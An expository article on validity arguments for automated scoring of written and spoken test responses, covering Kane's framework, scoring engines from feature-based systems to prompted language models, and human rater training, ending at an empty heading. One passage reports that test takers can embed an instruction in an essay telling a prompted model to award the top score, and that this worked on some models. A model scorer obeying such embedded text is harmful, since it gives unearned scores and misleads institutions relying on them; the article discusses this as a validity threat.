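# Validity arguments for the automated scoring of written and spoken test responses

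## Test responses, rubrics and scoring engines

Automated scoring is the use of computer programs to score answers that test takers compose themselves, such as essays or spoken interview replies. Some large tests already depend on it, including the TOEFL iBT, an English test whose scores many universities ask foreign applicants to submit. Software has scored the test's writing and speaking sections since January 2026. ETS, the American organisation that runs the test, trains the software on human scores and also uses human ratings to oversee it, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026).

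An admissions officer takes a writing score of 4 as a sign of how well the applicant writes. The testing body has to justify that interpretation with what specialists call a validity argument. The professional *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Williamson observes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exam regulator Ofqual, that most modern discussions accept that definition.

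### Why testing bodies turn to machines

A constructed response is an answer that the test taker writes or speaks rather than chooses from a list. Multiple-choice questions dominate large-scale testing for practical reasons, which ETS set out in its newsletter R&D Connections. People can answer many of them in a short time, so a test can cover a lot of material and scores depend less on which questions happen to be on it. But choosing an answer gives only indirect evidence that someone can build an argument or keep up a conversation. To get direct evidence, a tester has to ask test takers to do these things, and someone has to judge the responses.

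Liu, Brew and Blackmore cite a 1993 estimate that human scoring of ten constructed responses cost about $30, while scoring multiple-choice questions that gave equally reliable scores cost about one cent. These prices are three decades old, but the gap helps explain why testing bodies looked for an alternative. Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2020) also cite speed as a reason in *Digital Module 18*, a training course for test specialists. Williamson adds that some testing bodies hope for more consistent marking. In England, examiners must mark within a short period, and usually only one examiner marks each script.

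Researchers have traditionally studied the scoring of short answers and essays separately. Short-answer grading awards marks for correct content in replies of up to two or three sentences. Essay scoring mostly deals with pieces of about 300 words and awards marks more for the quality of the writing than for what the writer knows.

### What the score should reflect

A construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure, such as academic writing or spoken English. Scores can misrepresent it through construct underrepresentation, where they miss part of it, or construct-irrelevant variance, where they differ because of something other than the construct.

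A test of academic writing might ask students whether cities should ban cars and score their essays with a program that measures grammar, vocabulary and length. If one student argues from invented statistics in faultless prose, the program won't lower the score, because it doesn't measure evidence. The score therefore underrepresents the construct. Real programs have had this gap. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) cites ETS researchers who wrote in 2013 that essay-scoring systems did not directly judge whether an argument holds together, how well its evidence supports it or whether its facts are right. If another student raises the score of a thin essay by adding repetition, long words and a "however" in every paragraph, the increase is construct-irrelevant variance. Length is harder to classify, because good writers often produce more in the time allowed, but Aull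 notes that a longer essay is not always a more detailed one.

Automated scoring of speech can have the same two faults. Suppose a test asks people to listen to a short talk and summarise it aloud, and a program scores the recording on speed, pauses and pronunciation. A fluent speaker who misunderstands the talk would still do well, because the score doesn't measure comprehension. If the program also uses speech recognition software to transcribe the recording, a cheap microphone or a loud neighbour in the test room may garble the transcript, so that the candidate loses marks for mistakes they never made.

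Conversion to text can also make answers look better than they are, for example by removing spelling mistakes before scoring. Most exam answers in England are handwritten, so a machine would have to convert them first. Williamson warns that newer handwriting recognition, which uses language models, may "correct" apparent errors or substitute a common word for the one on the page.

### Rubrics, raters and true scores

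Most programs treat human scoring as the standard. A rubric describes in writing what earns each score level, and trained people called raters use it to score responses. According to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, the rubric for the GRE, its graduate admissions test, describes levels of overall quality on a six-point scale. Two good raters may still give the same essay scores a point apart. Specialists therefore define a response's true score as the average score it would get from very many equally qualified raters. They cannot observe this average directly, so they estimate it from the few ratings they have.

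### Four kinds of scoring engine

A scoring engine is any software that assigns a score to a constructed response. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) divides automated scoring into two steps, in which one algorithm extracts information from the response and another uses that information to assign a score. Each piece of extracted information is called a feature. Some questions can be scored with a simple rule. If "oxygen" is the only right answer, for example, the engine can check the response against a list of acceptable spellings.

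Engines differ in how far a person can follow the steps from response to score. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) ranks scoring methods by this transparency, with human raters at the top and prompted large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) at the bottom. The ranking has no separate place for fine-tuned models, which Williamson describes, but by the same reasoning they belong just above prompted models.

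The most transparent engines use features that stand for parts of the construct. ETS's essay engine, e-rater, measures such things as grammatical accuracy, sophistication of vocabulary and organisation; for speech, a developer might measure fluency. The training is usually a regression on human scores, which in its simplest form gives

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is the value of a feature and each b a weight. The regression picks the weights that make the squared differences between the formula's scores and the raters' scores as small as possible across a set of training responses. Human judgement enters through those scores and also through the choice of features, because a developer can keep out anything foreign to the construct. The choice is not always comfortable. Williamson notes that a feature such as length may bring an engine's scores closer to human ones and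 yet have no place in the construct.

Other engines use general features of language that were not designed to reflect the construct. A feature may simply record whether a certain sequence of words or letters occurs in the response. Alternatively, the developer may run the response through a language model to get an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. The developer then trains a scoring formula on human scores, much as before, without changing the language model. The human scores are the only link to human judgement in these engines. Williamson counts a simple logistic model over embeddings as fully interpretable, while Casabianca and colleagues rank such engines lower on transparency because people cannot readily interpret the inputs. Each view is right about part of the process. Anyone can inspect the formula's weights, but a test developer cannot learn anything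 about writing from a large weight on one number in an embedding.

A fine-tuned model scores the text of a response directly, with no separate list of features for anyone to examine. The developer starts with a model such as Google's BERT, which has already been trained on a large body of general text, and trains it further on responses that raters have scored. This adjusts the model's internal weights, which may number in the millions or billions. The link to human judgement is again the raters' scores. The developer controls those scores but not the text the original model learned from, and bias can come from either source.

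A prompted model receives the task, the rubric and the response, perhaps with a few scored examples, and returns a score without any training by the testing body. Human judgement enters only through the wording of the rubric and the prompt, and Williamson cautions that giving a model a mark scheme does not make the scheme part of the model. The same response may also receive different scores on different occasions, sometimes even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and the company that supplies the model may change it without notice. Prompting is attractive because one system can serve many tasks. This matters a good deal in England, where exam boards almost never try out questions beforehand and so have no scored answers for training. An engine that is not trained on raters' scores also cannot pick up the raters' biases from them, though it may carry others from its original training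 text.

Transparency and accuracy are separate matters. Williamson treats the reliability of the marks as an empirical question for every kind of engine.

### How testing bodies use a machine's score

Sole scoring uses only the machine's score. Contributory scoring combines it with a human score, usually as a weighted average. Check scoring uses the machine's score only to flag a human score for review, and another person rates the response if the two scores differ by more than a set amount.

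The choice of scoring design can change a result. Suppose a rater gives an essay 3 and the engine gives it 4.4. Any gap above one point calls for a second rater, who gives it 4. Sole scoring by the engine yields 4.4. A check design that averages the two human ratings yields 3.5. An illustrative contributory design that ETS describes averages all three scores and yields 3.8.

ETS has used these designs in turn on its own tests. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, studied e-rater as a check on GRE essay scores, and Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, made an empirical case for letting it contribute to those scores. On TOEFL speaking, one human rater and the SpeechRater engine replaced two human raters in August 2019, according to TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation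 site that quotes ETS's announcement. The 2026 version relies on the engine's score.

ETS's guidance favors contributory scoring when the evidence for the engine is good, since the combined score tends to be more reliable than a human score that the engine only checks. It suggests check scoring when the evidence is less clear and human raters alone when it is weak. For sole scoring, it calls for a separate system to detect atypical responses, those unlike the ones developers built the engine to score, because a standard scoring model may give them an ordinary score. Ofqual is stricter and does not allow AI as the only marker in the qualifications it regulates.

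Testing bodies can also divide responses between machines and people. In Massachusetts, human scorers mark the essays that the state's engine cannot score and check a percentage of responses throughout, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. This routing puts human effort where the engine is weakest. But two students may then face slightly different criteria, so Williamson wants continuing checks on whether the routing is fair to different groups. Having a person review every machine mark avoids this problem but saves no labour, and reviewers who have already seen the machine's mark may adjust their own towards it.

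### From punched cards to language models

Ellis Page, a former English teacher, began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and published on it from 1966. His *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) describes a trial with 272 school essays, each judged by at least four teachers. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program took thirty simple measurements, such as the number of commas and the average word length, and a regression weighted them to predict the teachers' ratings. The predictions correlated with the ratings at .71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Viadero's *Making the Grade* (1995) reported that Page was still testing the system that year. Chung and O'Neil (1997) reviewed it alongside latent semantic analysis, a technique that compares texts by their patterns of word use, and regarded both as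 first attempts at the problem. Engines with more elaborate features then entered live testing, including e-rater for essays and SpeechRater for speech, which was used in TOEFL practice tests from about 2008. Williamson cites later work with language models, including a 2021 study that fine-tuned BERT on scored answers and a 2024 study that gave GPT-4 a mark scheme without fine-tuning it.

Page called a quality that matters to a human judge, such as apt word choice, a "trin", and a countable substitute for it, such as the share of uncommon words, a "prox". His program measured proxes and largely ignored word order. Even so, when he compared its grades for 138 essays with those of four human judges, he found the five sets of grades indistinguishable for practical purposes, with pairwise correlations from .44 to .61.

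A scoring program that matches human raters' scores does not necessarily measure writing. ETS points out that reading and mathematics scores often correlate strongly too, although they measure different things. A testing body whose program matches its raters must therefore still decide what other evidence it needs before anyone can treat the machine's scores as a measure of the construct.

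## The structure of the argument from response to score

Agreement with human raters is the easiest evidence for a testing body to collect. Long before language models, measurement specialists worried that testers would collect whatever evidence was easiest. The usual remedy is the argument-based approach that Michael Kane set out in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), a research report for the American testing organisation ACT. Kane complained that the professional standards of the day explained how to gather each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing the kind a particular test needed. Of the 25 standards on validity, 16 dealt with comparisons between test scores and some outside measure.

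In Kane's proposal, the tester first writes out the reasoning that leads from test scores to conclusions about people, including every assumption it needs. Kane calls this the interpretive argument. The tester then gathers evidence on whether the reasoning holds and uses it to build the validity argument. Evidence matters most for the assumptions that look most doubtful at the start. With an essay engine, the doubtful assumption is usually that the engine responds to the qualities in the rubric, not that its scores resemble the raters' scores on ordinary essays.

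### From one essay to a decision

Suppose an automated scoring engine gives Ana's essay a 4 on a six-point scale, and a university excuses anyone with a 4 or higher from its first-year writing course. In Kane's scheme, four inferences connect the essay to the decision. The scoring inference goes from the essay to the 4 and assumes that a 4 describes the essay's quality. Generalisation goes from this one score to the average that Ana could expect over many similar tasks. Extrapolation treats that average as a sign of how well Ana writes elsewhere, for example in term papers. The decision inference goes from that level of writing to excusing Ana from the course, assuming that students who write at this level don't need it.

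Each inference needs its own evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who test trainees in simulations, lists the choice and training of raters under scoring, the number and spread of tasks under generalisation, and realistic test conditions under extrapolation. Good evidence for a later inference cannot make up for a flawed scoring inference. If an engine scored only length, Ana, who writes long essays on every topic, would get similar scores on every task. Generalisation would look excellent, but the scores would not describe the quality of her writing.

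The steps and their names vary. In *Does an argument-based approach to validity make a difference?*, Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson draw on their work between 2000 and 2007 on a validity argument for TOEFL. They call the scoring step "evaluation" and add a step called "explanation", which ties the expected score to a theory of language ability. An English framework by Shaw and Crisp adds a step before scoring to check whether the task draws out the right skills. If students can answer the question about cars well in three stock phrases, their responses won't contain the evidence that an engine or rater needs.

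Specialists also disagree about whether the decision belongs in the same argument. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) uses the term "interpretation/use argument", which covers both what a score means and how people use it. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) objects that supporting a score's meaning and supporting its use are incompatible concerns that should not share one name. On Cizek's view, the scoring inference is part of the case for a score's meaning, and the university's rule about the writing course needs a separate defence. Machine scoring makes this separation harder to maintain, because the way people use an engine can change the essays it receives.

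### A scoring inference worked through

The terms for the parts of a single step in an argument come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) retells his 1958 example, in which someone claims that Harry is a British subject on the ground that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the rule that justifies this step, in this case that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. The backing is the evidence for the rule, here the British Nationality Acts. A rebuttal is a condition under which the step fails, for instance that neither parent was British or that Harry has since changed nationality.

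For Ana, the ground is the text she typed and the claim is that it deserves a 4. The warrant might be that when this engine scores essays that applicants write for this kind of task, its scores reflect the quality the rubric describes. The warrant is deliberately narrow because the same engine may work well for one purpose, task or population and badly for another. Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang argued in a 2015 chapter, which Joanna Williamson quotes in the Ofqual working paper, that nobody can make a validity argument for an engine in general.

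Backing for Ana's 4 could include a review by writing specialists of what the engine measures, a record of how the developers trained it, and a comparison of its scores with those of careful raters on new essays. It could also include experiments that damage an essay's argument to see whether the score falls.

Now suppose that Ana copied her first two paragraphs from the question paper, that the engine doesn't check for copying, and that it would give the essay a 2 without those paragraphs. The warrant may still hold for most essays, just as the rule about Bermuda still holds after Harry changes nationality, but it doesn't justify a 4 for this one. Filters for atypical responses exist to catch such exceptions. Another exception can arise with prompted models, because a test taker can write an instruction in the essay telling the model to award the top score. Casabianca and colleagues tried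 this on several models, and it worked on some but not others.

Other findings undermine the warrant itself. If raters rescored 500 essays and found that the engine gave half a point too much to every essay with a memorised introduction, the testing body would have to do more than filter out odd cases. It would have to retrain the engine, restrict the warrant to tasks that don't invite memorised openings, or stop using the engine.

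Announcing machine scoring can also weaken a warrant. Developers usually test an engine on essays that people wrote for human readers. David M. Williamson, an ETS researcher, and his colleagues warned in 2012 that candidates who know a machine will score them are very likely to adapt, perhaps by concentrating on what the machine can measure. They added that research had largely ignored the problem. An engine that passed every test on the old essays may therefore receive different essays once it is in use.

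Writing teachers have made objections of this kind for decades, often without much effect on testing bodies. In *Validity of Automated Scoring*, an essay that first appeared in 2003, the writing scholar Michael Williamson (2024) blames this partly on language. Teachers tended to dismiss measurement research as "positivist", while measurement specialists did not regard a teacher's close reading of a program as structured evidence. Williamson urged teachers to learn the measurement field's idea of validity, in which validation is already a continuing argument. In Kane's scheme, a teacher who shows that a scoring engine rewards padding has supplied a rebuttal that the testing body has to answer.

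### Three parts of the backing

In *Probable Cause*, David M. Williamson (2013) gives the most detailed account of the backing for an essay engine. Williamson assumes a feature-based engine and asks for evidence that the engine covers the construct, that its scoring model is properly derived, and that scoring is properly carried out.

Coverage depends partly on individual features. A feature may measure its part of writing accurately or badly, and it may capture a quality that readers value or only something that tends to accompany that quality. It also has to work across the whole range of performance. For example, a count of grammatical errors may separate weak writers from average ones but not good writers from excellent ones. The features together also have to match the test's definition of writing.

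The derivation of the model covers the method for combining features, the size of the training sample and the influence of each feature. David Williamson points out that a regression can give little weight to a quality that is central to good writing. It gives more weight to features that predict raters' scores well, and a feature can predict them badly because the engine measures it badly.

Suppose raters give argument a weight of .6 and spelling a weight of .3, in standard deviation units, and the two qualities are unrelated across essays. The engine measures spelling perfectly, but its measure of argument correlates only .3 with the actual quality of the argument. Regressing the raters' scores on these two measures gives spelling a weight of .3 and argument a weight of .6 × .3 = .18. Spelling now counts for more than argument, which no rater intended, but no other weights on these two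 features would predict the raters' scores better. A developer who raised the weight on argument by hand would make the formula look more like the rubric but predict the raters' scores less well.

Proper scoring concerns live operation. A well-built engine can still produce bad scores if the software cuts off long essays or if nobody reviews the responses the engine cannot handle.

David Williamson described replacing human raters with a feature-based engine as trading random error for systematic error. Raters apply their standards unevenly, whereas the engine treats every essay the same way but may miss parts of the construct that raters attend to. The trade can be worthwhile if it helps testers find the source of an error and correct it. Joanna Williamson points out that this description no longer fits every engine. A prompted model's scores can vary from run to run, so a testing body that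 adopts one may take on both kinds of error.

### What the machine's score claims to be

The backing also depends on what the testing body claims about the relation between machine and human scores. David Williamson distinguishes four possibilities. Under prediction, the machine's score forecasts the score a rater would have given. Under complement, the machine represents some aspects of writing better than raters do and others less well. Under replication, it does exactly what raters do, including what they do badly. Under improvement, it represents the construct better than raters do because it has their strengths without their weaknesses.

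Replication is rarely the stated goal, since it would preserve the raters' inconsistency. But the 2025 guidelines of the International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) describe automated systems as typically designed to "emulate" human marking, which Joanna Williamson considers closest to replication. Programmes that combine a human and a machine score usually argue that the two complement each other, because the rater covers the whole construct and the engine adds consistency. A programme that later drops the rater has to show that the engine covers what the rater used to cover. David Williamson and colleagues therefore ask for a much closer fit between features and construct when the engine scores alone.

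Suppose that a testing body's only evidence is a close match between engine and rater scores on 1,000 essays. This supports the claim that the engine predicts human scores, which doesn't depend on how the engine arrives at them. It doesn't support the claim that the engine replicates human scoring, because two scorers can give the same score for different reasons. David Dorsey, Hillary Michaels and Steve Ferrara noted in 2024 that correlations can be high even when people and machines base their scores on different features. The match also doesn't support the claim that the engine complements raters, since overall agreement doesn't show which aspects of writing the engine handles better.

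Agreement statistics can make an engine look worse when it improves on human raters. If two hurried raters both give a plain but well-reasoned essay a 3, and a panel of experts agrees after a long discussion that it deserves a 5, an engine that gives it a 5 has scored it correctly. But that score will count as an error in every statistic of agreement with the two raters.

A machine can agree with a rater better than another rater does and still share the errors that raters have in common. In a sample of fewer than 250 TOEFL responses, Casabianca and colleagues found that two human ratings correlated .70, while the average of the GPT-4 and e-rater scores correlated .84 with the second human rating. Each rater has quirks that others don't share, and averaging scores from two sources removes some of the random error, so the average can come closer to a typical rater than another individual rater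 would. If raters in general score long essays too high, a machine that predicts the typical rater's scores very well will probably score them too high as well.

Bennett and Zhang accepted that if a testing body had complete evidence for its human scores, and the machine matched them almost perfectly, the two sets of scores could be treated as exchangeable. They thought this condition unlikely to be met, and so rejected human ratings as the sole standard. ETS's guidance similarly treats agreement with raters as the most important evidence that an engine measures the right thing, but as insufficient alone. In most programmes, then, the quality of the human scores limits how strong the case for the machine can be.

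Specialists also expect more evidence when scores have greater consequences. *Educational Measurement* (2026), the field's standard handbook, lists school admission and professional licensing among the uses where a single decision can greatly affect a person and is often hard to reverse. Bennett and Zhang add that the evidence needed also depends on how much the machine contributes to the final result. An engine that scores one short essay in a long multiple-choice test needs less evidence than one that largely determines a separately reported writing score.

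### Kinds of evidence and what prompted models add

Kane's method helps a tester decide which evidence to look for. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME) publish together, sort the evidence into five sources. Ofqual's working paper still cited the 2014 edition as current in January 2026. That edition mentions automated scoring only three times, and it was published years before language models were first used to apply rubrics.

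Casabianca and colleagues added fairness to the five sources as a sixth heading and listed the evidence that each type of scoring would need. The table gives examples from their list for an engine trained on raters' scores, followed by the evidence they add for a prompted model.

| Source of evidence | Example for an engine trained on raters' scores | Addition for a prompted model |
|---|---|---|
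| Test content | Expert review of features and their weights | None |
| Response processes | Expert notes on machine-scored responses at every score level | Expert review of the model's written reasoning |
| Internal structure | Agreement with raters; correlations among tasks | Reasons for choosing the model; record of prompts and examples; repeated scoring of the same responses |
| Relations to other variables | Correlations with other sections and other tests | None |
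| Consequences | Effects on teaching and on test takers, compared with human scoring | None |
| Fairness | Comparison of machine and human scores within groups | Report on the model's original training data; its results on established fairness measures |

Prompted models need additional evidence because they are not trained on raters' scores. An engine trained on those scores gets some support from the evidence for them. A prompted model can run without any human scores, but the testing body must still validate it afterwards by comparing its scores with a sufficient sample of human ones. Casabianca and colleagues conclude that prompted models need more extensive evidence overall.

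They want a written reason for the choice of model, preferably with results from trials of several. They also want a record of the prompt and the alternatives that developers tried, because small changes in wording can shift the scores. Scoring the same responses repeatedly shows whether the standard has moved, and testing bodies already check human raters this way. In one trial, a fine-tuned Llama model gave identical scores every time and GPT-4 did not, although both were set to minimise randomness.

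Some of the additions are weaker than they look. The model's written reasoning resembles the notes that an expert attaches to a sample essay, but it may not reveal the response process. In 2023 Naismith and colleagues, whom Joanna Williamson cites, gave this warning about GPT-4's explanations of its ratings. If specialists find the explanations sensible, that shows the model can justify a score in the language of the rubric, but not that those reasons produced the score. The report on training data has a practical problem, because the testing body cannot fully specify that data.

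Two practical guides cover most of the same ground, and each adds a little. The *Validity Argument Roadmap for Automated Scoring*, which Dorsey, Michaels and Ferrara published in 2024, sets out eight stages of documentation in a repeating cycle. The cycle begins before an engine exists, with a description of the construct and the reasons for using automated scoring, and ends with a check that score reports match the intended interpretation. According to HumRRO, the research organisation behind the chapter, the role of outside audits and the pace of change in AI remain open problems. The ITC and ATP guidelines ask testing bodies to document how the software normalises text before extracting features, a step where errors can enter unnoticed. They also call for a planned response to errors and disruptions during a test.

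### The dispute over opaque engines

Much of David Williamson's backing assumes that someone can look inside the engine and relate what they find to the rubric. Nobody can yet do this satisfactorily with a fine-tuned or prompted model. Joanna Williamson gives the example of an exam board that, without further evidence, would not know whether a model had scored only the first half of an answer. Specialists disagree about how much this should count against such engines.

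In 2015, Bennett and Zhang advised testing bodies to keep well-trained and carefully monitored human raters in the process unless a broad base of evidence justified using the machine alone. Their main reason was that "human raters can understand what they read. Computers, at least as yet, cannot."

That was true of the engines they had in mind, which combined measured features, but it is hard to defend for the strongest models of 2026. Given Ana's essay, such a model can state her thesis, find the paragraph that contradicts it and explain why a statistic doesn't support her conclusion. Ofqual's paper nevertheless holds that language models lack true semantic understanding, and Dorsey, Michaels and Ferrara ask how far the lack of human-level understanding limits what a validity argument can claim. A philosopher might still agree with them, but a testing body doesn't have to settle whether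 models understand. Its warrant is only that the score depends on the things in the essay that a competent reader would notice.

A scorer that can understand an essay may still score it on the wrong features. A tired rater may judge an essay by its opening paragraph, and a model that could explain the flaw in Ana's argument if asked might give her a score that mostly follows her vocabulary. Lottridge and colleagues found in 2023 that engines built on BERT gave undeserved credit to shuffled words and off-topic essays more readily than an older feature-based engine did. BERT is far weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence about what those can do, but it does show that a more sophisticated language model is not automatically a safer scorer. The claim that computers can't understand text is no longer a general reason to keep raters, although it still applies to simple feature-based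 engines. Bennett and Zhang's condition, a broad base of evidence, doesn't depend on that claim and is as reasonable now as it was in 2015.

Steve Ferrara and Saed Qunbar argued in 2022 that automated scoring with AI would be impossible if the field insisted on full transparency. They would accept an engine if "significant portions of the engine's features are explainable and construct relevant" and its scores are at least as accurate as human scoring. This standard is attractive because developers could meet it, and human scoring is not fully transparent either.

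Joanna Williamson asks what would count as a significant portion. The share of variation in scores that the explainable features account for would be a better measure than the number of such features, because some features influence the score far more than others. An engine might have eight explainable features and two opaque ones, and the two opaque ones could account for most of the differences between scores. Researchers are working on ways to measure such shares, but they have not yet agreed on a standard.

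The second condition has a deeper problem, because testers usually judge accuracy on essays by agreement with raters, which shows only that an engine can predict their scores. Suppose that grammar and organisation explain 60 per cent of the variation in an engine's scores, and that the rest comes from an opaque component that tracks the style taught in expensive schools. If raters also give higher scores to students from those schools, the engine could satisfy both conditions. A student who argues well in a different style would then lose marks for something outside the construct. The proposal therefore needs a third condition, evidence about what the opaque component responds to. The proposal is also hard to apply to prompted models, because they have no list of features to divide into explainable and unexplainable ones.

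Developers may not always need an opaque model to get accurate scores. Joanna Williamson cites researchers who call it a myth that black-box systems are generally more accurate. In the comparison by Casabianca and colleagues, the feature-based e-rater agreed with raters better than GPT-4 did on all three tests, but that was an early version of GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how newer models would compare. As a compromise, a neural model can estimate qualities that people can name, such as the relevance of the evidence, and a simple formula can compute the score from those estimates. Specialists could then inspect the formula, but they would still have to check that each estimate measures the quality it is named for.

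John Zerilli and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2019. They accept that neural networks are opaque but deny that they are much more opaque than people. They argue that demanding full explanations from machines but not from human decision-makers is a double standard. The objection is persuasive for scoring. A rater can cite the rubric, but Michael Williamson, who did not especially favour machines, argued that a rubric cannot explain the basis of human judgement of a complex performance.

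Jocelyn Maclure replied in 2021 that the double-standard argument compares the wrong things. An individual judge may be biased or inconsistent, so courts surround judges with procedures designed to limit the damage. Joanna Williamson sees the same arrangement in exam marking, where boards train markers, standardise them and monitor their work. A fair comparison would set the machine against this whole system rather than a single rater's mind. Adams, who criticises the argument on similar grounds, added in 2023 that people know the social norms behind human decisions, which makes those decisions easier to understand even when the decision-maker doesn't explain them.

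Maclure's reply refutes the claim that human fallibility excuses lenient rules for machines. It doesn't show that an opaque machine can never be good enough, since institutions can supervise machines too. In some respects a machine is easier to check. A tester can submit the same essay 100 times, changing one sentence each time, which no human rater would tolerate. The tester could find out in an afternoon whether a model ignores the second half of Ana's essay.

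Not all the checks that work on human raters work on an engine. Suppose each rater's personal error has a standard deviation of .6 points. If two raters score independently, the standard deviation of the error in their average falls to about .42, because their errors partly cancel out. But if an engine underrates a certain kind of essay by half a point, a second run of the same engine will underrate it by about half a point again. ETS's guidance similarly distinguishes a gap between two raters, which reflects individual quirks, from a gap between rater and machine, which may also contain a systematic difference. More machine scores of the same kind don't remove that difference. An institution that supervises an engine needs checks that are independent of it, such as regular human scoring of a sample, essays whose scores experts have agreed in advance, and a person to whom Ana can appeal.

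## Evidence about the human scores: rubrics, raters and reliability

Most of the checks that an institution can run on its engine depend on people. Raters score the monitoring sample, and experts have to agree on what the test essays deserve. Feature-based engines and fine-tuned models are also trained on human scores. The testing body then evaluates the finished engine against a separate set of human scores, and a prompted model needs this evaluation too. Because the quality of these scores limits how strong the case for the engine can be, ETS sets out in its guidance how to produce them and what to record at each step.

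Raters' random errors do less harm than the errors they share. If raters give some essays a 3 on one day and a 4 on another for no good reason, the errors go in both directions, so a developer with a large training sample can average much of them out. But ETS has found that engines are nearly always too inaccurate to use when they are trained on scores for which the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between two raters is below .60. QWK measures agreement, correcting for chance and penalising large disagreements more. A larger sample does not reduce errors that raters share, such as scoring long essays too high. The engine only learns to reproduce these errors more exactly, and it looks accurate because the human scores used to evaluate it contain the same errors.

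### Writing the rubric

At ETS, test developers start from the definition of the construct, decide what in a response would show each skill, and then describe what earns each score level. ETS also wants independent experts to review the rubric before anyone uses it. If the construct includes supporting a claim with evidence but the rubric mentions only clarity, training the raters will not make the scores reflect the use of evidence.

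The form of the rubric depends on the question. Joanna Williamson distinguishes objective, points-based and levels-based mark schemes. Objective schemes give the one correct answer, and points-based schemes list the elements that earn credit. Levels-based schemes, which essays usually need, describe several standards of performance and leave the marker to choose the best fit.

A levels-based rubric can be holistic, with a single score for the whole response, or analytic, with separate scores for aspects such as content, organisation and grammar. An essay with good ideas and poor grammar might get the same holistic 4 as one with poor ideas and good grammar, and the score gives an engine trained on it no information about the difference. Analytic scores give developers a separate target for each aspect, but they take raters longer. Analytic scales may also suit inexperienced raters better.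 *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a 2011 study by Barkaoui in which novice and experienced raters differed less in severity on analytic scales than on holistic ones.

### Exemplars and consensus scores

A phrase such as "generally well developed" means little to new raters until they have read essays that fit it. Testing bodies therefore collect exemplars, which are real responses that experts have scored as models for each level. ETS advises choosing several kinds of response at every level and, for spoken answers, a range of accents and speeds. If every top-scoring exemplar has five paragraphs, raters may treat that format as a requirement for the top score.

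The set of exemplars should also include atypical responses, such as off-topic ones, so that raters learn how to score them or when to pass them to a more expert colleague. These exemplars are more important when machines do the scoring, because a testing body cannot judge whether its engine's filter for atypical responses works unless people have first handled such responses correctly.

Several content experts or senior raters then need to agree on a consensus score for each exemplar. ETS wants regular reviews of these scores, because some exemplars turn out to be confusing once raters use them. Removing every exemplar that raters disagree about would gradually leave the set without borderline and unusual essays. In a hypothetical programme that ETS uses to illustrate its advice, an expert rereads each doubtful response and may turn a borderline one into training material.

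### Recruiting, training and qualifying raters

Minimum qualifications for raters depend on the test. For its 2021 state tests, the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2021) required scorers of high school work to have a four-year degree related to the subject. For grades 3 to 8, it asked for 48 college credits, including at least two classes related to the subject. ETS recommends that testing bodies recruit raters from a wide range of backgrounds, because raters with different perspectives can offset one another's biases.

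Davis (2014) gave a typical course of training to 20 experienced English teachers, who scored recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test. In the first session, the teachers relied only on some scored examples and their own sense of quality. Davis then introduced the rubric, examples with explanations, and practice in which the teachers saw the reference score after each attempt. They scored in three more sessions over about three weeks. Training should also cover personal bias, especially for speech, because a voice can reveal a lot about the speaker.

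Raters then take a qualifying test, in which they score responses with known consensus scores and must reach a set level of accuracy. Programmes commonly allow a second attempt. ETS suggests checking whether results on this test predict accuracy in live scoring, but people who fail normally never score live, so the comparison covers only those who passed. ETS therefore proposes a special study in which some of those who failed also score under live conditions.

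### Monitoring live scoring

During live scoring, supervisors mix pre-scored responses into each rater's queue without identifying them. English exam boards call these responses seeds, and they typically make up about 5 per cent of an examiner's work, according to *Marking consistency metrics* by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira. A scoring leader can also rescore some of a rater's ordinary work. That check is weaker because the leader's score is one person's judgement rather than a consensus.

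Scoring a sample of responses twice shows whether raters agree with each other, but not whether they have all drifted together, for example by becoming more lenient since last year. To detect drift, a programme has current raters score old responses and compares the new scores with the originals. Once a year, a hypothetical programme described by ETS mixes 2,000 responses from the past three years into the scoring queue. It investigates when the average score for responses at any original level has moved by more than a quarter of a point. Drift is especially confusing once an engine is in use, because a gap opens between human and machine scores even though the engine has not changed.

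ETS wants programmes to decide in advance what level of inaccuracy will lead to retraining or dismissal, and when they will void a rater's scores and replace them. Programmes should also remove voided scores from the engine's training data. Those that move to sole machine scoring still need this system, because they need new human scores to check the engine. It may be harder to run, since raters would work less often and ETS recommends retraining them after a long gap.

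Each step leaves a record that the testing body can use in its validity argument.

| Step | Record | Doubt that the record addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | How developers got from the construct to the rubric; independent review | Does the rubric leave out part of the construct? |
| Exemplars | How staff searched for and chose them, including atypical ones | Have raters seen the full range of responses? |
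| Consensus scores | Names and qualifications of the panel | Whose standard are raters applying? |
| Recruitment | Raters' qualifications and the make-up of the group | Can these people judge this material? |
| Training | Materials, quality checks and surveys of raters | Did raters learn the rubric as its writers meant it? |
| Qualifying test | Pass mark, results and their link to later accuracy | Did weak raters get through? |
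| Seeded responses | Each rater's accuracy over time | Did raters keep to the standard? |
| Drift study | Old and new scores for the same responses | Has the standard moved? |
| Retraining and voiding | Thresholds set in advance and actions taken | Did bad scores reach test takers or the engine? |

### Severity, central tendency and halo

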